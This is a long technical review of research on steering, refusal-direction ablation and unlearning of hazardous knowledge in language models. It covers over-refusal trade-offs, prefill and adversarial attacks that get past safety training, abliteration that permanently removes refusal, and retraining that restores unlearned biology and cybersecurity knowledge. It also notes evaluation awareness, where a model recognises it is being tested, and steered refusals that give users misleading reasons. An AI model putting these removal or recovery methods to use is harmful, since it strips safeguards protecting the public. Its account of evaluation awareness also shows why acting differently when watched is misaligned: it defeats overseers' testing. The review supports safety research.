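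| Coefficient | Safety directions: harmful declined | Safety directions: harmless declined | Other directions: harmful declined | Other directions: harmless declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 24% | 93% | 22% |
| 30 | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |
| 60 | over 99% | 99% | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | over 99% | 99% | 93% |

The safety directions at strength 30 and the other directions at strength 60 give almost the same result, about 97% refusal of harmful prompts and about 64% over-refusal. The two groups differ much more in potency than in the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. For every direction, going from 10 to 30 did mostly harm, changing refusal of harmful prompts by between −2 and +6 points while raising over-refusal by 14 to 53 points.

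None of the 44 combinations of direction and coefficient would make the model decline at least 95% of harmful requests and at most 5% of harmless ones, since the lowest over-refusal rate was 20%. But Joad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts for the test. Half of the harmless ones were prompts that the unsteered model had wrongly declined, so the over-refusal rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower.

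The results at the lowest dose, a coefficient of 10, are the hardest to interpret. By construction, the unsteered model declines 50% of the harmless prompts, but at this dose it declined only 20–29%. Steering toward refusal shouldn't reduce over-refusal, and Joad and colleagues don't explain why it appeared to. If these directions have a therapeutic window, it is probably near this dose, where the measurements are least trustworthy.

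Their main comparison, across Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, used a single high strength for each model. At those strengths, nearly every direction made the models refuse at least 85% of harmless prompts, and directions are hard to tell apart once a model refuses almost everything. The curves at moderate strengths are better evidence of a shared trade-off. In Llama, small doses were somewhat selective. A coefficient of 1 raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44% to as much as 60%, and over-refusal from 26% to between 30% and 34%. However, the accuracy figures printed beside these rates don't match them, so the Llama results need checking.

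Over-refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Joad and colleagues used an automatic classifier that agreed with human raters on 96% of the replies where the humans agreed with one another, but it counted some requests for clarification as refusals. For example, when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the classifier marked the model's reply as a refusal because it asked what food the friend liked.

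The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the reason the model gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on 25 harmful prompts, using the direction for requests that treat it as a person. All of its refusals cited its own limitations, for example that it is a computer program and has no body. Such replies count as successes in a simple tally of refusals, even though they give the user a misleading explanation.

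Researchers have also strengthened refusal with features from sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported finding features in Microsoft's Phi-3 that could steer refusal. Joad and colleagues tried a similar approach, combining ten features for each category. In Gemma, every combination that raised refusal of harmful prompts to 94% or more also raised over-refusal to at least 84%. The crime features did even worse in Llama. At the highest strength, the model refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

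### MMLU after ablation

The ablation experiments below removed the whole refusal direction (λ = 1), so each gives one point on the damage curve and can't show whether removing only part of it would do less damage.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) measured six models' accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after ablation. They also removed a random direction as a matched control.

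| Model | Score before ablation | Change, refusal direction removed | Change, random direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 points | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 points | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 points | +0.1 points |

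Four of the six models scored slightly higher after ablation. Qwen3 32B changed the most, losing 2.1 points. This loss may be real, since removing a random direction left its score almost unchanged.

The test had too few questions to show that any loss was very small. Singh found that compressed models typically flip 14% of MMLU answers between right and wrong. At that rate, a 95% interval would extend 2.3 points below each measured change, so none of the six models would pass a one-point budget under Raj's rule, though five would pass a three-point budget. Ablation may flip fewer answers than compression does, which would narrow the intervals and make the results more reassuring.

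In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger change in the same models. An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer by writing its first few words and letting the model continue. The researchers did this, then asked each model whether it had meant to give that answer. Before ablation, Qwen3 14B answered yes 74 percentage points more often for its ordinary answers than for its manipulated ones. After ablation, the gap was close to zero, while its MMLU score had changed by only 0.4 points.

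Removing the refusal direction brought this gap to within six points of zero in all six models. Removing random directions also narrowed it in several models, and in Qwen3 14B by about as much. Part of the effect may therefore come from removing any direction. In either case, MMLU didn't detect the narrowing.

Ablation also reduces refusals that have nothing to do with danger. Joad and colleagues removed a safety-related direction from Gemma and tested it on requests that it couldn't sensibly fulfil. The unmodified model had declined all of them, but the modified model declined only 34–45%, depending on the category. A model that no longer declines impossible or incomplete requests may invent answers instead, and a developer who tests only the model's knowledge would miss this.

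### Losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed a refusal direction from four such models: Qwen3 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the models on three difficult benchmarks: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and BBEH Mini, a collection of reasoning tasks.

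Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5–30% of the original score, so a score of 60% would fall to between 42% and 57%. Some of the individual losses could easily be noise, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. Noise is less likely to explain the overall pattern. If gains and losses were equally likely and the twelve results were independent, ten or more losses would occur only about 2% of the time.

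The reported capability tests included no random-direction control, so they don't show how much of the loss is specific to refusal.

Ablation also left some of GPT-OSS 20B's chains of thought unfinished at the token limit. On prompts that all four models normally refuse, ablating one of the two directions tested raised the unfinished share from 2% to 40%, as the model fell into loops or wrote gibberish. With the other direction, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used for the benchmarks, the share was 4%. This kind of breakdown is therefore unlikely to explain most of the benchmark losses, although the share could be different on mathematics problems.

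### Model, method or test?

The contrast between these results could come from the models, from the way the researchers chose a direction, or from the tests.

Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 8B appears in both studies. Its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points after ablation when it had to answer within four tokens. In the reasoning tests, ten of the twelve results were losses, so Qwen3 8B must have lost accuracy on at least one of its three benchmarks. The same model can evidently look damaged or undamaged depending on the test and the direction removed.

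The method may explain some of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues normally rejected any direction whose removal changed the model's output probabilities too much, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the strongest effect on refusal among settings that still gave mostly coherent, complete answers. A less selective choice could remove more useful information along with refusal. But no direction for Gemma 3 12B met Nguyen and colleagues' limit, and they concluded that ablation had removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour from that model as well. Its MMLU score still rose by 0.1 points, so a model can be damaged without its MMLU score falling.

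The most likely explanation is answer length, which may also be why Raj's steered models did worse on written maths than on multiple choice. If ablation added a 0.1% chance per sentence of a mistake the model never recovers from, it would spoil only 0.1% of one-sentence answers but 26% of chains of thought with 300 sentences.

One could test this directly by removing the same direction from Qwen3 8B and running MMLU and AIME both with and without a chain of thought. If accuracy fell only when the model reasoned at length, the length of the answer would be the cause. If AIME scores fell in both modes, the difficulty of the problems would be a better explanation. Until someone separates these factors, an unchanged MMLU score after ablation is weak evidence that a model will still perform well on long reasoning.

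### Optimism and self-justification

Some changes don't make answers wrong, so an accuracy test can't detect them. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes by comparing Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with versions whose weights had been edited to permanently remove refusal.

Each model predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Fafuła collected five answers per prediction over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. Each modified model saw the same evidence and instructions as its original. The unmodified models never declined the task, so the modification had no refusals to remove, and any consistent difference between a modified model and its original was a side effect.

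| Change after removing refusal | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions that a stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła had predicted it before collecting the data, and it appeared in both model families, for large and medium-sized companies, and whether the market rose or fell. The 95% confidence intervals, which treat each week as one independent observation, were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen.

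The other results are exploratory. Both modified models wrote more about their decisions and used fewer words of doubt, but Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words after the experiment had begun. His prediction that the modified models would give fewer low-confidence answers failed because almost no answers from any of the four models fell in the range he had specified.

Stated confidence rose considerably in Qwen but fell by less than one hundredth of the scale in Gemma, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. A developer who measured only one family would misjudge the other.

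These shifts don't look like a general loss of ability. All four models always answered in the required format, and the two Qwen models scored identically on every instruction-following check. In Gemma, though, the share of answers naming a specific event or price that would change the decision fell from 95% to 85%. The modified models were more optimistic, but no model showed any skill at predicting the market.

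The main weakness is that Fafuła didn't include a matched control with a random direction removed, so the optimism could come from editing the weights in general. Both modified models also came from the same developer, whose method isn't fully public, and the experiment used only one task, in Polish. The experiment also didn't separate optimism about stocks from optimism about everything, so a more cheerful tone could have produced the same result.

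The effects of a packaging error could also be mistaken for effects of removing refusal. In this study, the modified Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting instructions, which garbled the prompt. Fafuła noticed the problem, discarded the first run and repeated it with the correct template.

### Over-refusal and adversarial prompts

Developers may also want to weaken refusal only slightly, so that a chatbot stops refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering can do this without changing anything else, a property they call specificity and divide into three kinds. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, here the refusal of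 harmful requests. Robustness specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour even under unusual conditions, such as prompts written to get around its safety training.

The study applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The examples used to build the steering directions included properly declined harmful requests. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for partial orthogonalization, a method that aims to preserve genuine refusals.

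| Model | Harmless lookalikes answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to adversarial requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +57 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +35 | −2 | −2 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +28 | +2 | +4 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +20 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −10 |

The intervention appears to do almost no damage in every column except the last. (Gemma's GSM8K result is uninformative because the model also scored zero before steering, mostly for not following the required answer format.) In the adversarial test, which combined 100 harmful requests with 25 attack prompts, all four models became less safe.

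The other methods gave similar results. Safety under attack fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. Llama 3.1 8B replied safely to 55% of the adversarial requests before steering, but to only 25–36% afterwards. Goyal and Daumé saw the same pattern when they steered models to rely more on documents supplied with a question. The models followed relevant documents more faithfully, but irrelevant or misleading ones also distracted them more.

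A few combinations of method and model also failed the ordinary tests. One trained vector lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 29 points and made its text much less fluent, and several methods lowered Llama 3.2 3B's safety on plain harmful requests by 7 or 8 points. Most of the other combinations would have passed a review that covered only knowledge, maths, fluency and plain harmful requests.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial wording makes the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. If so, pushing the model to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would also make it more likely to answer disguised harmful requests. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations from one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

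GSM8K scores changed little in most combinations even though the models had to write out their working, so testing with written answers doesn't always reveal damage. The scores may have stayed stable, unlike those of the reasoning models, because grade-school problems need far shorter solutions than competition mathematics, or because these interventions targeted over-refusal instead of all refusal.

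If a developer will accept a loss of at most five points in safety under attack, only one of the 20 combinations qualifies, and that vector lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 29 points. None of the combinations is therefore usable at its chosen strength, although most would be if the developer tested only plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé chose each strength to maximise the difference between the rates at which the model answered harmless lookalikes and plain harmful requests. A lower strength might lose less safety under attack while still reducing over-refusal somewhat. Finding out would require running the adversarial test at every strength.

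## Can hazardous knowledge be unlearned before useful knowledge goes?

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still contain that knowledge, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can obtain it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, but it may also remove knowledge that users need, such as ordinary virology or how to secure a server.

### Scoring the fall toward chance

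*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so its expert writers asked about precursors, neighbouring topics and single components of dangerous work. A model with a low score probably lacks the background to help build a weapon, but a high score is less informative because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

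As on MMLU, random guessing scores about 25%, so complete forgetting means a score of 25%, not zero. A score far below 25% would mean that the model still recognises the right answers and avoids them. Efficacy is therefore best measured as the share of the possible fall that has taken place:

$$E = \frac{A_0 - A}{A_0 - 25}$$

*A*₀ is the percentage of correct answers before unlearning, and *A* is the percentage afterwards. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a model's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. The biology drop is about twice as large in percentage points, but the two drops are almost equal as shares of the possible fall, at 84% and 83%.

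On 1,273 questions, a model that guesses would usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%, so small differences near 25% mean little. A broken model that answers "A" to everything also scores about 25%, so a WMDP score is hard to interpret without a capability score.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the benchmark together with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and keep them unchanged on ordinary text. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, or losses, both calculated at one chosen layer.

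The forget loss applies to hazardous text:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over tokens of } \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation vector of token *t* in the model under training, *u* is a random vector of length 1, and *c* is a number the developer chooses. Because *u* stays fixed during training, the loss pulls the activations of all hazardous tokens toward the same meaningless point, *cu*. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing large activations from an early layer. This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof that the output stops depending on the prompt when steering is extremely strong.

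The retain loss applies to ordinary text:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over tokens of } \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the same token's activation vector in the original model, so this loss penalises any change. The total loss is *L*forget + *w* *L*retain, where *w* sets how much the retain loss counts. The intervention's strength, or dose, increases with *c*, the number of training steps and the learning rate (the size of each step), and decreases with *w*.

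A simple case shows why no choice of *c* and *w* can guarantee selective forgetting. Suppose the model gives a hazardous text and a harmless one exactly the same activations, *h*₀, so that training can't move one without the other. The total loss is then lowest at

$$h = \frac{c\,u + w\,h_0}{1 + w}$$

This point lies a fraction 1/(1 + *w*) of the way from *h*₀ to *cu*. With *w* = 1, the representations of both texts move halfway to the meaningless point *cu*, and with *w* = 99, they move 1% of the way. RMU can scramble the hazardous text and spare the harmless one only if the model represents them differently.

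The choice of retain set also matters, because the retain loss directly protects only the subjects that set covers. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on closely related text could teach the model the unlearned material again. The training therefore did not specifically protect ordinary virology.

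### Small average losses, large local ones

In 2024, Li and colleagues reported the following results for RMU:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 44.0% to 28.2% | 58.1% to 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 49.7% to 29.0% | 72.6% to 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 52.0% to 30.8% | 68.2% to 67.1% |

RMU produced 79–89% of the possible drop in WMDP scores and lowered MMLU scores by at most two points. Three older methods did far worse on Zephyr. The one that worked best on biology produced half of the possible drop, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6.9 points and the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43 on a scale from 1 to 10.

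If a loss of up to two points on MMLU is acceptable, RMU seems to have a window in all three models. The results for individual subjects are less encouraging. Zephyr's scores on college biology and college computer science held up, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "unlearns too much", since the MMLU questions on those last two subjects test introductory knowledge.

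An average over 57 subjects can hide such a loss. If all subjects had the same number of questions and two of them fell from 60% to 25%, the MMLU average would drop by only 1.2 points. Zephyr's one-point loss could therefore reflect the near-total loss of two subjects. A developer who wants to preserve a model's knowledge of virology needs a separate limit on the loss in that subject.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a more precise approach. In 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy used them to find biology features in two small Gemma models, then suppressed those features while the models ran. The dose in this method depends on how strongly features are suppressed and how many are suppressed. Setting features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to make them negative. Suppressing a single feature could make a model fail some of the WMDP biology questions with little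 damage outside biology, but this removed only part of the hazardous knowledge. Covering more topics required suppressing several features at once, which caused side effects similar to or larger than RMU's.

### Damage at equal forgetting

An unlearning method can preserve more useful knowledge simply because it removes less hazardous knowledge. To control for this, *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) applied four methods to Zephyr 7B, tuned each until it scored close to 25% on WMDP, and then compared their MMLU scores.

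| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| SAUL | 26.8% | 25.1% | 54.2% |
| BLUR | 26.2% | 25.3% | 54.0% |
| Sharp Min–Max | 26.0% | 26.0% | 53.5% |
| Relearning-resilient unlearning | 26.2% | 26.2% | 41.4% |

With SAUL, the paper's own method, the developer chooses a required level of forgetting in advance. A controller increases the pressure to forget until the model reaches that level, then reduces the pressure, eventually to zero. After that, training only protects other knowledge. On WMDP, SAUL's advantage over BLUR was only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

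Three of the methods lost between 3.9 and 4.6 points on MMLU. The fourth lost 16.7 points, half of the model's lead over random guessing. At this level of forgetting, the first three methods have a usable setting if a loss of up to five points is acceptable, but none of the four does if the limit is two points.

Lowering WMDP scores the last part of the way to chance may damage general capability the most. With RMU, Zephyr lost one point on MMLU at 84% of the possible fall, whereas the methods in the table achieved about 96%. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), RMU made the same model forget slightly more, lowering its WMDP scores to 29% and 27%, and MMLU fell by three points instead of one. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so this is only a hint about how damage grows with forgetting. Newer methods may do better. *Disentangling Forgetting from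 Utility* (2026) reports one with lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to make a model unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. It also penalizes the text's grammar and common words along with its dangerous facts.

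Gradient ascent can reduce a model's scores to chance on every test at once. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, applied it to Llama 3 8B, targeting the WMDP biology material. The model's WMDP biology score fell from 67.3% to 25.1%, and its MMLU score fell from 57.4% to 24.8%. Training on ordinary text at the same time raised the final MMLU score only to 26.8%. RMU lowered the same model's WMDP biology score almost as far, to 27.2%, but left its MMLU score at 55.2%.

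Better settings reduce the damage, but it remains large. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set brought Zephyr close to chance on WMDP but lowered its MMLU score by 15 points, to 43%. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant that makes smaller updates on text the model has already forgotten, left MMLU at 44%. The best of the paper's own methods, which also suppresses the answers the model would be most likely to give instead, left it at 54%.

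In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) compared forgetting across eight unlearning methods at roughly equal capability damage. The methods were all based on gradient ascent or closely related to it. They chose settings for each method that reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 45% to about 35%. At those settings, the model's WMDP biology score fell from 53% to between 36% and 41%.

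Measured against random guessing, the models had lost about half of their general knowledge and 44–59% of their knowledge of hazardous biology, so the forgetting was barely selective. None of these settings comes close to what a developer would need to remove 95% of the hazardous knowledge and keep 95% of the rest.

### Removal that lasts

A score of 25% shows that a model fails to answer, but the knowledge may still be in its weights, and a little further training may bring it back. This is a particular concern when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then train the model. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model face a similar risk.

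A relearning test measures whether forgetting survives such training. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) ran one in *SHRED* using TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about fictional authors. Researchers teach a model the facts, then try to make it forget some of them, called the forget set. Because the facts are invented, Hu and colleagues could include an ideal control, a model that had never seen the forget set. They trained each model for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 question-and-answer pairs in the forget set, then measured how much the average probability of the correct answers had risen.

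| Model | Rise after brief training |
| --- | --- |
| Never saw the forget set | 0.05 |
| Unlearned with SHRED, their own method | 0.15 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.47 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.67 |

The 40 examples by themselves account for a rise of 0.05, as the control shows. Any rise above that is recovered knowledge, so most of the facts were still easy to recover after RMU. The test used a small model and invented facts, which may be easier to recover than hazardous biology. The RMU setting is also unclear. Hu and colleagues describe RMU as near zero before the relearning test, but their main results report a probability of 0.82, so the test must have used a different setting.

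Li and colleagues had suspected such a weakness. RMU changes only three layers, and they wrote that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. In their tests, simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations identified the correct answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for attack prompts broke the original Yi 34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The search covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and neither test allowed the attacker to change the weights. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported that training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of RMU models.

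A stricter test of forgetting moves the efficacy curve to higher doses but leaves the damage curve where it is. Suppose an unlearning method has a therapeutic index of 10 and both of its curves have a slope of 4. If it must work on 95% of items and harm at most 10%, it needs an index of at least 3.6, so it has a comfortable window. If lasting removal takes four times the dose, the index for lasting removal is 10/4, or 2.5, and the window is empty because any dose high enough for lasting removal does too much damage.

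In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the relearning-resilient method damaged general capabilities more than the other three methods. During training, it searches for the small weight change that would best restore the forgotten knowledge, and trains the model to lack that knowledge even after the change. At the same WMDP score, it had lost about 12 points more on MMLU than the others, so it would exceed a five-point limit on MMLU loss that they met.

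However, this comparison matched the methods' WMDP scores before relearning rather than after, so it shows how much capability the resilient method lost but not how much resistance it gained. It may have gained little, or the other three methods might have needed equally damaging doses to match its resistance. SAUL and Sharp Min–Max also guard against small changes in the weights, with much less capability loss, but Choi and colleagues warn that such protection doesn't by itself imply resistance to attempts at recovery. To compare windows for lasting removal, researchers would have to tune all the methods to the same score after relearning and then measure MMLU.

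### Asking a second time

Some unlearned knowledge returns without any further training. Pan and Wang asked Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B the WMDP biology questions, then asked them to reconsider their answers. After gradient ascent, Llama scored 25% on its first answers and 41% on its second. The version also trained on ordinary text scored 48% on its second answers. The request to reconsider gave no information about the answers, including whether the first was right, so the improvement must have come from knowledge still in the model. Zephyr's score rose only from 25% to 29%.

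They also told the models which answers were wrong and removed those options. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time, but Llama after gradient ascent was right 68% of the time. By a rough calculation, the original Llama would have scored about 72% on the same questions with the same options removed, assuming the unlearned model's first answers were effectively random. Gradient ascent therefore left most of the knowledge recoverable.

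Gradient ascent also reduced Llama's MMLU score to chance, and part of that loss may likewise be an inability to choose an answer on the first attempt. If so, single-question tests overstate both the hazardous knowledge removed and the general knowledge lost. The model would still be useless to anyone who expects a correct first answer.

RMU resisted both kinds of follow-up question much better. In Llama, its score stayed at 27% when Pan and Wang asked the model to reconsider. With the wrong option removed, it scored 37%, close to chance. But the model had also become much less responsive to correction. When told that its answer was wrong, it chose a different one only 18% of the time, whereas the original model almost always did.

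A more serious side effect appeared in longer conversations. Pan and Wang held a multi-turn conversation with each model, then asked it an MMLU question. The table shows the two RMU models' accuracy on that question.

| Earlier conversation | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.2% | 54.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions on sociology | 60.9% | 55.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions from WMDP biology | 23.0% | 25.3% |

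After a conversation about hazardous biology, the models did no better than guessing on general questions. This is probably because a language model draws on its activations from earlier in the conversation, including those that RMU has trained it to scramble. In an ordinary MMLU test, each question starts a fresh conversation, so the test can't detect this damage. Pan and Wang used WMDP questions for the earlier turns, so their result doesn't show whether a student's ordinary questions about viruses would have the same effect.

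Pan and Wang also varied the dose through the learning rate. With stronger unlearning, models recovered less of the removed knowledge in follow-up questions, but they also changed their answers less often, until they almost never did. A follow-up test can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that always repeats its first answer, so a developer also has to check that the model can still correct its mistakes on harmless subjects.

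Tests with written answers can mislead in other ways. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives two examples from TOFU. After gradient ascent, a model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and three standard measures of remaining knowledge fell to zero, a perfect score for forgetting. After NPO, a model still stated the fact it should have forgotten, that another author mainly writes in English, but in different words from the original answer, whose probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06. Because probabilities must add up to one, making one sentence less likely makes others more likely, often paraphrases.

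### Questions that the forget set doesn't cover

To make a model unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, researchers train it on documents supplied with WMDP and then test it on the WMDP questions. Hu and colleagues checked how closely the documents match the questions by searching the documents for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

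Many of the cybersecurity matches were coincidences, including four of the five that Hu and colleagues examined. One question asks why a Windows computer has stored a password in a particular format, and the answer is that the password contains a special character. The matching document contains the word "specially" in a passage about attacks on graphics memory. The fifth match was real. The document shows the command for setting up one type of connection in a hacking tool, and the question asks about another type.

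From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the documents teach the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very uncertain, because one real match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. Their range is also slightly above the 9% obtained by taking one fifth of 46.1%. A document can also teach an answer without using any of the same long words. The biology material matches its questions much better by the same crude measure, but they didn't examine individual biology matches.

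Even a rough mismatch between the documents and the test questions helps to explain the results. Hu and colleagues' own method, which suppresses the most informative words in each document, lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points, while RMU lowered it by 16 points in the same model. If the documents don't contain most of the answers, RMU must have disrupted the model's understanding of cybersecurity more broadly, which would also explain why its score on the MMLU computer security questions fell.

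Broad disruption isn't necessarily a failure. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training because they wanted a method that could remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge after training on a limited sample of it. An attacker won't restrict questions to one set of documents. But a WMDP score doesn't show whether a method removed only the dangerous part of the field or all of it. A developer can find out only by testing the model on harmless questions from the same field.

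### Dual-use knowledge

Some facts are both dangerous and useful. A security engineer needs to know how attackers break into computers, and a researcher who develops gene therapies needs to know how to modify viruses. If a hazardous question and a harmless one depend on the same fact, no method can make a model fail the first without risking failure on the second, which limits how far even a precise method can reduce the damage.

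The minimum damage to useful knowledge depends on how much hazardous knowledge has to be removed. Suppose there are 100 hazardous questions, of which 60 depend on facts with no peaceful use and 40 depend on facts that a virology course also teaches. A perfectly precise method could make the model fail the first 60 without removing any useful knowledge. To make it fail 95, the method would also have to remove the facts behind at least 35 of the shared questions, and the model would then fail the parts of the course that rely on them. The same field can therefore have a therapeutic window when the model must fail 60% of hazardous questions but none when it must fail 95%.

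None of these experiments measures the floor, which is the damage to useful knowledge that even a perfectly precise method would cause. RMU's loss of virology combines this unavoidable damage with damage from imprecision, so it shows only that the floor is no higher than that loss. Three methods ended at about 54% on MMLU in Choi and colleagues' comparison, but this is weak evidence of a common limit. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, and dual-use knowledge matters in only a few of them. Methods with similar designs may also have similar faults.

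Li and colleagues had trouble with retain sets close to the forget set, which is a little more informative. Some hazardous and useful knowledge may be inseparable, or RMU may be too crude to separate it. A developer could test this by measuring virology and WMDP biology together while increasing the protection for ordinary virology. If virology recovered while WMDP stayed near 25%, most of the original loss would have been avoidable. If the two scores always rose together across many different methods, a high minimum of unavoidable loss would be the better explanation.

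Li and colleagues included chemistry questions in WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge, but did not attempt to unlearn that knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability. For biology and cybersecurity, they suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original. This wouldn't reduce the useful knowledge lost in unlearning, but many of the people who most need that knowledge would still have access to it. Students and independent researchers without approval would not, and the developer would have to keep attackers from obtaining the original model.

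## Does the window close as models grow?

Most measured windows come from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the window may narrow as models become more capable. A model would recover from weak steering, and the window would close if any steering strong enough to prevent that recovery also made the model incoherent.

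The post's main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers sometimes steer against it, in effect trying to make the model falsely believe it is not being tested, so that it behaves as it would in ordinary use.

### A false fact in Gemma 3

To imitate this, the post's author had Claude steer Google's Gemma 3 models toward saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Claude made the steering vector by taking the activations at the last word of "The caracara is an owl" and subtracting those for the same sentence with "hawk". It then asked each model what type of bird a caracara is, at a range of steering strengths. Efficacy was the share of replies containing "owl", and damage was the failure rate on five simple Python problems.

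The smaller models had a range of strengths at which they wrongly called the caracara an owl and could still write code. This range shrank as the models grew, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smallest models showed the same trend on a question about geography and another about planets.

Five problems are too few to locate the upper edge of a window. A model that solves all five could still fail up to 45% of similar problems, so the width of the smaller models' windows is uncertain. The small number of problems matters less for the largest models, because incoherent text would exceed any reasonable limit on damage.

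The vector is a bigger weakness. It came from one pair of sentences, and neither "owl" nor "hawk" is the right answer, so nothing in its design lowers the probability of "falcon". The two later questions did use the right answer in the pair. More examples might have helped. When Bas and Novak steered a model toward a vegan persona, the effect of vectors built from more examples kept growing at higher coefficients. People who replied to the post recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. One of them had tested a different method of their own on four Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear barrier.

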